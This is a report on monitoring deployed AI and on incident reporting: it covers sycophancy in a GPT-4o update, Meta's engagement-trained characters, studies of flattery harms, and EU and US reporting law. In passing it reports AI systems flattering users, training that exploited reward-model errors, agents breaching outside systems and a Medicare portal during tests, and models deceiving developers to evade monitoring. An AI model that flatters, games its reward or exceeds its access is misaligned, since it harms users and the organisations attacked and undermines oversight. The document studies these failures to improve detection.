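Both times, Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation, its evaluations didn't reproduce the faults, and several overlapping changes produced a confusing mix of symptoms. These problems recurred even though Anthropic had promised in 2025 to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on live systems. It hasn't explained how much of that it had done by March 2026. The new faults were also in a different place, and an evaluation that sends fresh tasks straight to a model won't detect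 a bug that appears only when someone returns to a Claude Code session after an hour. In 2026 Anthropic immediately ruled out the servers that run its models, which may reflect better monitoring there. Its newer promises apply to the product itself. Anthropic says that more staff will use the public version, that it will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's instructions, and that it will gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

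Anthropic learned things from user reports that its metrics had not shown. In September 2025, complaints about Opus 3 led it to reverse the compiler-related change for that model, eight days after doing so for Haiku 3.5. In 2026, it said that people who used the product's feedback command or posted reproducible examples online had made it possible to find and fix the problems. Users also showed that they preferred better answers to faster ones, a preference that tests of speed and accuracy could not have established. Anthropic hasn't published how many reports it received or how many proved useful, so a reporting rate can't be calculated for either case.

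An experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests why automated graders can't simply replace user complaints. The researchers had a language model improve flawed answers from real conversations, with and without the user's objection. It fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it. An automated grader then compared the two versions in cases where only the one written with the objection had fixed the problem. It chose the corrected answer 34% of the time, though it could also declare a tie. These figures are uncertain because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and human reviewers agreed with that model only weakly on real conversations. On errors the researchers had planted, where human reviewers agreed with it strongly, the grader chose the corrected answer 55% of the time.

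## Why can user ratings and engagement mislead?

An explicit rating is a judgement a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a number of stars or a choice between two answers. Engagement is what users do, such as continuing a conversation or coming back the next day. Operators collect both because they cost little and arrive long before anyone knows whether an answer was right. Both are proxies for how much a chatbot helps its users, and a chatbot can score well on them while leaving users worse off.

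Engagement is harder to interpret than a rating, because the same behaviour can have opposite causes.

| What the user does | Usual reading | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the conversation | The answer was engaging | The answer was wrong, and the user is trying to correct it |
| Asks for a new answer | The first one was poor | The first one was good, and the user wants another to compare |
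| Returns the next day | The chatbot was useful | The user has come to depend on it |
| Leaves | The user lost interest | The user got what they needed |

Ratings are easier to interpret than engagement, but they record how an answer feels at the time, and its value may become clear only later. When Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt he could claim a reduced fare, the answer looked clear and helpful. If he had given it a thumbs-up that day, the rating would have been sincere, and it would have stayed in the airline's data after the airline refused his claim.

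### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Ratings can also mislead before anyone makes them a target, and the two problems need different checks.

Some signals are biased from the start. If users give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, the average rating overstates the value of flattering answers, even when the operator only monitors it. As with a biased sensor, collecting more data doesn't remove the error.

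Other signals work well until the operator optimises them. Suppose users continue the conversation after 60% of helpful answers and 30% of unhelpful ones, so continuing is a fair sign that an answer helped. Suppose also that one answer in 100 ends with a teaser, such as an offer to reveal one more trick, and that users continue after 90% of these whether or not the answer helped. Teasers hardly affect the measure while they are rare, but a model trained to keep people talking will learn to add one to every answer. Users then continue after 90% of both helpful and unhelpful answers, so continuing no longer indicates whether an answer helped.

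An operator can detect a biased signal at any time by comparing it with a better measure. But a signal that passes this comparison before training can still become misleading afterward, so the operator has to repeat the comparison on each newly trained model.

### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

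OpenAI trains its models for such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to how the model uses memory.

Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive signals from users, and it launched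 the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The sycophancy was probably easier to notice than Claude's routing fault because the update reached all the model's users within two days.

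OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. In its post, OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, and the rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which one was responsible. The case is firm evidence that a model can get good ratings and A/B test results while behaving in a way that leads the company to withdraw it within days, but it is weaker evidence that training on ratings caused that behaviour.

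### Meta's engagement tests

Meta made engagement its explicit goal for AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the underlying model, eight of which Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024. Meta compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, and seven of the eight increased engagement.

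The tests measured engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of periods during the week, such as days, in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Depth can rise even if nobody uses the product more. Suppose 50 casual users send two messages a week and 50 keen users send 20, an average of 11. If a new version drives away half the casual users, the average among the remaining users rises to 14. Breadth would fall, so it helps that Meta reported both.

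Meta also trained models to predict several user signals, including emoji reactions and whether the user continued within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues decided against using these predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, because they found four biases:

- Users often gave no rating to an early question that clarified their request, and then gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. A model trained on these ratings favours long answers over clarifying questions.
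- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the ratings reward flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict approval by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the answer.
- The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user already was before the latest answer.

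The bias at the end of conversations suggests how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could have encouraged flattery in GPT-4o even if users never meant to reward it. Nie and colleagues make this comparison, but their evidence comes from a small study, and they don't report how large any of the biases was.

V12 was the one deployed version that failed. Its breadth was almost unchanged (up 0.05%) and its depth fell by 2.9%. Before deployment, Meta compares each version's answers with its predecessor's using a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. V12's predicted win rate was 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. The paper concludes that training had exploited errors in the reward model, which is the second kind of failure under Goodhart's law. Meta now treats a win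 rate above 65% as a warning.

This explanation fits the figures, but Meta didn't test it by retraining V12 with less optimisation, and the 65% limit is based on eight deployments, one of which failed. V12's heavy use of emojis, which the paper also mentions, can't explain the result alone, because emoji use had also spiked in V11, which increased depth by 18.2%.

V12 counted as a failure because engagement fell, and a version that raised engagement by making people dependent would have counted as a success. The paper assesses its models on engagement, safety and how well they follow their characters' instructions, but not on users' wellbeing.

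A seven-day engagement test can show that a new version caused people to use the product more that week, but it gives little evidence of whether they benefited. Suppose the new version raises the average from ten messages a week to 11. Everyone may be sending 11 messages, or 1% of users may have gone from ten to 110 while the rest stayed at ten. The average is the same in both cases, but the second would be a reason to look for compulsive use. A week is also too short to reveal whether people have withdrawn from their friends, and part of the increase may be curiosity about something new.

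### Approval compared with other measures

Testing whether users' approval tracks their welfare requires a measure other than approval. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used people's willingness to repair a conflict. They first showed 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was. On average, the models still endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

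Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then compared sycophantic answers with answers that disapproved of the user's actions. In two of them, participants imagined a conflict that others had judged to be their fault. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophantic answers, in points on seven-point scales.

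| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair | Quality of the answer | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, answer labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In every experiment, the answers that participants rated higher also made them less willing to apologise or make amends. An operator choosing between the two chatbots by ratings or by participants' intention to return would have picked the sycophantic one. The ratings did not influence the models, so these experiments are good evidence of a bias that exists before any training.

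The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use, where participants' willingness to repair their conflicts fell by about 10%. Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do straight after one conversation, not what they later did. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants often took neutral answers as agreement, so the differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism.

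Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's data to look for real conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement or lead the user to act against their values. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000. They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

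Among users who showed signs of actual harm, those who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. This is consistent with users approving at first and regretting it later, but the low ratings are partly a result of the method, because such cases were often identified by the user's expressions of regret.

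The study shows that the risky parts of the conversations didn't put most raters off, but it can't show that users preferred those parts. Users chose whether to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The classifier that labelled the conversations also made mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would amplify the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke risky answers, generated 32 answers to each and selected the one that a preference model scored highest. Anthropic had trained that model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did not substantially change the share that were risky. A bias in raw ratings therefore need not pass into the model if the reward includes other considerations, which is consistent with OpenAI's belief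 that its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy. But picking the best of 32 answers is mild optimisation compared with full reinforcement learning, and the automated grader that identified risky answers was noisy.

### Do users know their own interests?

One objection to these findings is that users are adults who can decide what they want from a chatbot, and that it is paternalistic for researchers to call their preferences mistaken. Some evidence supports this. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users tested the chatbot by proposing bad ideas or compared its answers with those of other models. Others deliberately sought affirmation because they were dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. The researchers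 conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. However, people who post about flattery have already noticed it, so the study can't show how many users haven't.

Recognizing flattery may also do little to protect users from it. Dan Jurafsky, senior author of the experiments on conflicts, told Stanford (2026) that users know models flatter them. Yet when Cheng and colleagues labelled the same answers as coming from either a person or an AI, participants trusted the answers labelled as AI less but were influenced by them just as much. Participants also often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair.

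User ratings are close to the ground truth on matters of taste, such as whether an answer should be short or warm in tone. They are much weaker evidence when an answer's value depends on something the user can't check, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or when the answer affects someone else. For example, a user who is advised not to apologise after quarrelling with a friend may be satisfied with the advice, but the friend never rates it.

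An operator can respect users' judgement without relying on their first reaction. If someone likes a message on Monday but by Wednesday regrets sending it, they have made two judgements, and the second is better informed.

### Asking later and measuring something else

An operator can collect that second judgement with a delayed survey, for example by asking a random sample of users a month later whether they acted on the advice and would do so again. The main difficulty is that many people don't reply. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users regret following a chatbot's advice, and 20% of them answer the survey, compared with 40% of the others. The operator receives 360 replies, 40 of which express regret, and estimates the rate at 11% when it is 20%.

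Follow-up surveys can lose most of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. The study links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower wellbeing through reduced contact with people. It corrects statistically for dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left. It also can't rule out that people turned to chatbots because their lives were getting worse.

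Random assignment deals with that second problem. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. Surveys measured how well participants felt other people understood them, how much time they spent with others, and whether they preferred advice from AI. The effect in the title developed over time, so a rating of a single answer could not have revealed it. An operator could run a similar test by keeping a random group of users on the old version for some months and giving both groups the same survey.

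Surveys still miss people who don't realise that anything is wrong. In Anthropic's data, most users who adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement continued to believe them, and these users would probably say they were satisfied.

### Expert review and a different use for ratings

Experts can recognise a false belief that the user and the chatbot share, and some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that didn't show up in the metrics. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such impressions, even when A/B tests look good. One success doesn't show how reliable the testers are, because OpenAI hasn't reported how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. A vague impression is also hard to act on. Reviewers have something definite to judge if they are given a written question, such as whether the chatbot would have given the same advice if the user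 had held the opposite opinion.

The question reviewers are asked matters as much as their training. Meta relied mainly on trained annotators for its rewards and asked them to rank answers by how engaging they were. However careful the annotators were, their rankings could not show whether an engaging answer was good for the user.

Operators can also stop training on ratings and use them to choose which conversations to review. A biased rating then wastes some of the reviewers' time, but it doesn't push the model towards flattery. Thumbs-down ratings are useful for this because, as OpenAI notes, they usually mean something went wrong. Reviewers also need a random sample of the other conversations, because users may enjoy harmful answers. Meta compromised by keeping its predictions of thumbs-up ratings and continued conversations as extra scores for selecting training examples, which limits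 their influence without removing it.

An operator that trains on preferences can first separate the qualities that earn approval and remove those it doesn't want. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them to predict which answers a judge would prefer. The resulting weights rewarded sycophancy. The researchers changed that reward to a penalty and trained new models, whose answers depended much less on users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of the training.

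A grader scored sycophancy by comparing the model's answer with its answers to the same request with the user's opinion removed. This is a more direct test than asking whether an answer sounds flattering, because agreement can be sincere. The judges in this study were AI models, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work on real users' ratings. A model trained on the new reward could also learn to satisfy the graders without giving better advice, so the operator would still have to check it against a measure not used in training.

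## How do incident reports reach regulators and the public?

Most complaints and ratings stay inside the company that collects them. An incident report can take the same information to a regulator, which can order changes and compare companies, or to a public database that anyone can search. Regulators seldom see faults directly, so they usually depend on the company to report them.

### From the affected person to the regulator

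Suppose an employer in the EU ranks job applicants with another company's software, which marks down people who have taken long sick leave. A rejected applicant complains to the employer. The employer asks the software company, which finds the fault and reports it to the national authority. If half the cases that reach each of these three steps go no further, the authority hears of one in eight.

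The contract between the two companies may prevent incident reports from being passed on. It may forbid each company from sharing the other's confidential information, or fail to state who must report a fault and how quickly. A clause that names a contact and a deadline for forwarding serious complaints would be easy to add.

Both companies have a reason to keep quiet, because a report that the software discriminated could help the applicant sue. For the most capable general-purpose models, the European Commission has published a reporting template and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure some companies, but the facts in a report can still damage them.

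Unclear definitions can also keep incidents from being reported. The EU's AI Act counts a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. Such a breach is harder to recognise than a death, and a court could take years to decide whether software that ranks applicants broke equality law. An employee who reads an applicant's complaint may not realise that it describes a reportable incident.

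The developer may also know too little to report properly. New York's governor addressed this problem in her memorandum on signing the state's RAISE Act. If an unaffiliated company has modified a model, the developer's report may describe the limits of what the developer knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring.

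Some reports can reach regulators without going through the company. The EU's AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems, can investigate after a complaint. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who disclose a specific and substantial danger to public safety, and it bars contracts that would prevent these disclosures. Members of the public can also report incidents directly to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

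### Legal duties compared

In the AI Act, "provider" means the developer and "deployer" means the operator. The entries for Articles 72 and 73 follow Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act as it stood in July 2026. The state entries follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act. The crash-reporting entry refers to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The last entry refers to the medical-device reporting rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

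| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider of a high-risk system, which must monitor it | None; the duty is continuous | No clock | Lifetime of the system |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | When the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement |
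| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Not specified | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | When the developer determines that one has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
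| US crash reporting for automated driving | Manufacturers and operators named in the order | Crash with specified harm or damage, if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it | Notice of the crash | 5 calendar days |
| US medical-device reporting | Manufacturers; hospitals and other facilities | Possible link to a death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also malfunctions likely to cause one if repeated | Awareness | Manufacturers: 30 calendar days, or 5 working days for urgent risks; facilities: 10 working days |

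The 15 days allowed by Article 73 are a maximum. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. While investigating, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A company that needs to roll a system back quickly should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version.

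The two US state laws apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident
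- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

These thresholds are high. A chatbot that gives thousands of people wrong refund advice would not meet any of them.

The US crash-reporting order has a much lower threshold, but it misses dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, such as when Waymo cars illegally passed school buses. The order used to require some reports within one day, but the version in force since 16 June 2025 allows five days (Mayer Brown, 2025).

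Several EU sectors have their own reporting rules. For medical devices and financial services, the AI Act requires a separate report only when the incident concerns fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan decisions as an example from financial services. Most of the Act, including Article 73, does not apply directly to motor vehicles and certain other listed products.

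### When the duties take effect

In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The law did not postpone the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the chapter's start date remained 2 August 2026, when the Act's remaining provisions began to apply. But the two articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The reporting duties therefore probably have no practical effect until the later dates.

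The high-risk duties will apply to ranking software put on the market before 2 December 2027 only if the company significantly changes the software's design after that date. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

Guidance is also incomplete. In September 2025, the European Commission invited comments on draft guidance for Article 73, which assumed the article would apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires, which could leave hiring-software companies only three months to use it.

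The reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission published its template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

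### What a clock that starts at awareness leaves out

Every fixed deadline in the table starts when someone learns of the incident, so none of them limits the detection delay. Suppose the fault in the ranking software begins on 1 March and the company learns of it on 1 September, 184 days later. With a 15-day deadline, the authority receives the report by day 199. A three-day deadline would bring that forward by 12 days, or 6%, to day 187. Finding the fault a month earlier would bring it forward by about 30 days.

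When a reporting deadline starts only once a company becomes aware of an incident, the company can even benefit from not searching its logs, because the deadline never starts if nobody finds the incident. Article 72 is the main safeguard against this in the table, because it requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data. But it sets no minimum sample or maximum time to detect a fault, so a company could comply with a fairly slow system.

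It is also unclear whose knowledge counts in a large organisation. At OpenAI, for example, one team knew about the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack, but the leaders of incident response did not. New York's wording partly addresses this problem because the clock can start when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, so the developer can't gain time by postponing a formal decision.

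Regulators could measure the detection delay by asking when the fault began, when anyone first noticed a sign of it and when the company recognised it. California and New York require incident reports to include the date of the incident, but they don't require the date of its discovery. From the required information alone, an official can't tell whether a report filed long after the incident reflects slow detection or a missed deadline.

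### Late and missing reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding numerous crash reports that the company had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. It attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. A reporting channel can fail like the system it covers, so a company needs to test it, for example by checking a sample of crashes in its vehicle data against the reports it has filed.

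A prompt report may still leave out what matters most, as California's regulator said of Cruise's first account of its 2023 collision.

Studies of MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices, have found both late and missing information. Everhart and colleagues reported in 2025 that most reports from manufacturers arrived within 30 days, but about one in ten took more than six months. Their study covered all devices, so it doesn't show whether reports about AI devices arrive faster or slower than others.

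In a 2025 study of AI devices, Babic and colleagues found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports and that important information was often missing. The lack of reports about the other products is hard to interpret. They may be safe or little used, or doctors may not have noticed their errors. A doctor who discovers a missed tumour, for example, may attribute the miss to a difficult scan.

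Public AI incident databases have a different bias because they rely heavily on news coverage. A chatbot that insults a celebrity may prompt dozens of articles within a day, while a credit model that wrongly refuses loans to 5,000 people may prompt none if those people never learn why they were refused. These databases are useful for finding examples, but a rise in entries may only mean that journalists have become more interested in AI.

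Mandatory reports will do little to correct this bias for the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), legislators and the governor can receive them, but companies may be able to have trade secrets redacted. New York's reports are also confidential. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from 2028. Such summaries can show that incidents are increasing, but they may not help the operator of a similar system recognise a fault.

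### Counts without usage

Even with complete reports, a regulator can't judge how safe a system is without knowing how much people use it. Suppose company A reports 40 crashes over 80 million miles driven by its cars, and company B reports 10 over 5 million miles. A reported four times as many crashes, but its rate was 0.5 per million miles, a quarter of B's rate of 2.

Crash rates can also be distorted when companies report different shares of their crashes. If A reports 90% of its crashes and B reports 30%, their true rates are about 0.56 and 6.7 crashes per million miles, so A is about 12 times safer. A regulator that ranked the companies by number of reports would penalise A, even though it is safer and reports more of its crashes.

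NHTSA warns that users of its crash data must understand the data's limitations to interpret it accurately. Miles are also only a rough measure of exposure, since a mile in a crowded city centre has more hazards than a mile on an empty road. To measure exposure, a medical regulator would need the number of scans a system has read, and an AI regulator would need the number of conversations or agent tasks, preferably separated by type of use. Companies already have these figures, but none of the incident-reporting duties described above explicitly requires a usage figure in the report.

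### Three disclosures in 2026

Three incidents from 2026 show how much time can pass before outsiders hear of a problem.

| Company | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Deployed or under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 June, an agent's access to Australia's Medicare portal | August | Australian government told on 10 September | Not established |
| Anthropic | From April, breaches of outside organisations | By 30 July | 30 July | Under test |
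| Google | May | By September | Confirmed in September | Under test |

The Australian government heard about the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. OpenAI discovered the incident in August, so detection took between 44 and 74 days and notification took the remaining 10 to 40. A 15-day deadline starting at discovery would have sped up notification only if OpenAI had discovered the incident before 26 August, and it would not have shortened detection, which was the longer part of the delay.

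For Anthropic and Google, at least three months passed between the first event and disclosure. The dates don't show how much of that time was spent on detection and how much on deciding what to say. OpenAI's interval ends with a notice to the affected government, while Google's ends with a confirmation. A company may warn a victim privately well before it makes a public statement, so comparing the intervals would not rank the three companies fairly.

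Whether a system is deployed affects which laws apply. The AI Act excludes testing before a system reaches the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. If an agent escapes a test environment that was meant to be closed, it is debatable whether the test becomes a real-world one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act can cover internal use, and their forms include a question about it. But under both laws, a break-in that injures nobody and causes less than a billion dollars of damage generally qualifies as a reportable incident only if the model deceived its developer in the way the laws describe. Serious intrusions during tests could therefore fall outside all three laws.

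### Reports of flaws from outside researchers

An incident report normally describes something that has already happened, while a flaw report describes a weakness that could cause harm, such as a way to make a chatbot reveal another user's data. Software companies have long accepted flaw reports from outside researchers, who tell the company privately, give it time to correct the flaw and then publish the finding.

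Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for general-purpose AI in 2025. They recommended standard report forms, company programmes that accept flaw reports and protect researchers who act in good faith, and a centre that passes reports on to everyone affected. Researchers need protection because testing a model for dangerous behaviour can violate its terms of use, and those who report a flaw may lose their accounts or face legal threats. The centre would help because a method that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

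Such a system could shorten the detection delay, since flaws could be reported before anyone is harmed. It would work best for flaws that an outsider can reproduce by using the product. Researchers can't see most private conversations or a company's internal tests, so they would have had little chance of detecting the incidents in the table. Publishing details before every affected company has a fix could also help attackers.

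### The case against broader duties

Reporting takes time from the people trying to stop the incident. A company with ten employees may have to take its only engineer off the repair to do it, while one with 5,000 can assign a team. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the US transport department presented its 2025 changes to crash reporting as a way to streamline the process and focus on critical safety information. Short deadlines can also lead companies to guess at the cause, although the EU and both states allow them to add to or amend their first report.

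Confidentiality is a reasonable concern too. A detailed report may contain patients' records, trade secrets or instructions for exploiting a weakness that the company hasn't yet fixed. These risks justify withholding some details from the public, at least temporarily, but are a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator with secure systems.

Regulators can miss important reports when they receive too many. Suppose a regulator has five reviewers who can each read 1,000 reports a year, and a broad new reporting duty brings in 100,000, of which 50 describe serious faults. If the reviewers choose at random, they will read 5% of the reports and find two or three of the 50. Automated sorting would improve on this, but the software would also make mistakes.

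These objections are strongest against a duty to report every minor fault immediately. A regulator could require fast individual reports of serious harm and of break-ins to outside systems, and quarterly totals of everything else, along with usage figures. The ranking-software company would then count a complaint about a slow web page in its quarterly totals and send a full report on the applicants its software had wrongly marked down.

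## How is a feedback loop designed and tested?

To design a feedback loop, an operator decides before launch which signals to collect for each harm and what staff will do when a signal changes. Rao and colleagues say that validated monitoring methods are only beginning to emerge, and that who should monitor a system and how often are still open questions. Design procedures therefore rest mostly on reasoning and lessons from past failures.

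A chatbot that gives medical advice and answers a million requests a day can illustrate the steps. All the figures about it are invented.

### Two channels for each harm

The operator first lists the harms the chatbot could cause, because starting with the metrics it already collects would leave out any harm that nobody has measured yet. For each harm, the operator then chooses a fast proxy and a slower, more trustworthy check. The table shows in brackets the delay between an answer and a usable signal.

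| Harm | Fast proxy | Slower check | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dose above the safe maximum | Automated grader compares doses with a drug reference (10 minutes) | Pharmacists judge a random sample (3 days) | Switch off answers about doses |
| No advice to seek urgent care in an emergency | Share of answers to listed warning symptoms that recommend it (1 hour) | Doctors judge a random sample, including messages without those symptoms (3 days) | Put a fixed emergency notice above every answer |
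| Refusal of safe questions | Refusal rate (10 minutes) | Survey of users a week later (10 days) | Pause the rollout |
| Worse advice in one language | Grader's flags, counted by language (1 day) | Clinicians who speak the language judge a sample (7 days) | Return that language to the earlier version |
| A harm nobody foresaw | Rise in complaints (1 day) | Reports from pharmacies and poison centres (weeks) | Pause the rollout and investigate |

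A second check adds little if it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose a new version of the chatbot looks up doses in a drug reference that contains errors, and the grader uses the same reference. The grader will pass the resulting wrong doses. Pharmacists who use a different reference can catch the errors if they don't see the grader's verdict first. But they judge only 400 of the million answers a day, so they will miss rare faults that a grader can find by checking every answer.

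A good proxy should also avoid triggering an alarm over a harmless change, such as a flu outbreak that alters what people ask. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* proposes a monitor for predictive models that measures how far several models disagree. In tests that included hospital data, the monitor raised few false alarms when the data changed without making predictions worse.

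### Thresholds and the authority to act

Suppose the grader normally flags between 0.7% and 0.9% of answers. The operator might have the software page a clinician on duty when the rate stays above 1.2% for an hour, and switch off dose answers automatically if it reaches 2%. The operator should apply these thresholds separately to each language and to any group testing a new version.

The baseline has to come from a period that people have checked. If software keeps updating the baseline from the latest data, it will treat a fault that lasts long enough as normal. To reduce this risk, LinkedIn's monitoring system leaves out the most recent three days of data when it predicts the normal value (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *AlerTiger*).

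The operator then names the person who decides on each response, and a deputy. Responsibilities are often unclear. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources and found organisational and skill gaps described as a problem in 30 of them. Only the difficulty of tracing a fault to the right component came up more often, in 31. They recommend settling who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alerts and who may approve a response.

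The named person also needs authority to carry out the first response without calling a meeting. A written rule should state what evidence requires stopping the activity. Without such a rule, staff can trace an alert correctly and still let the activity continue, as happened at OpenAI two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### How long each stage of a rollout must last

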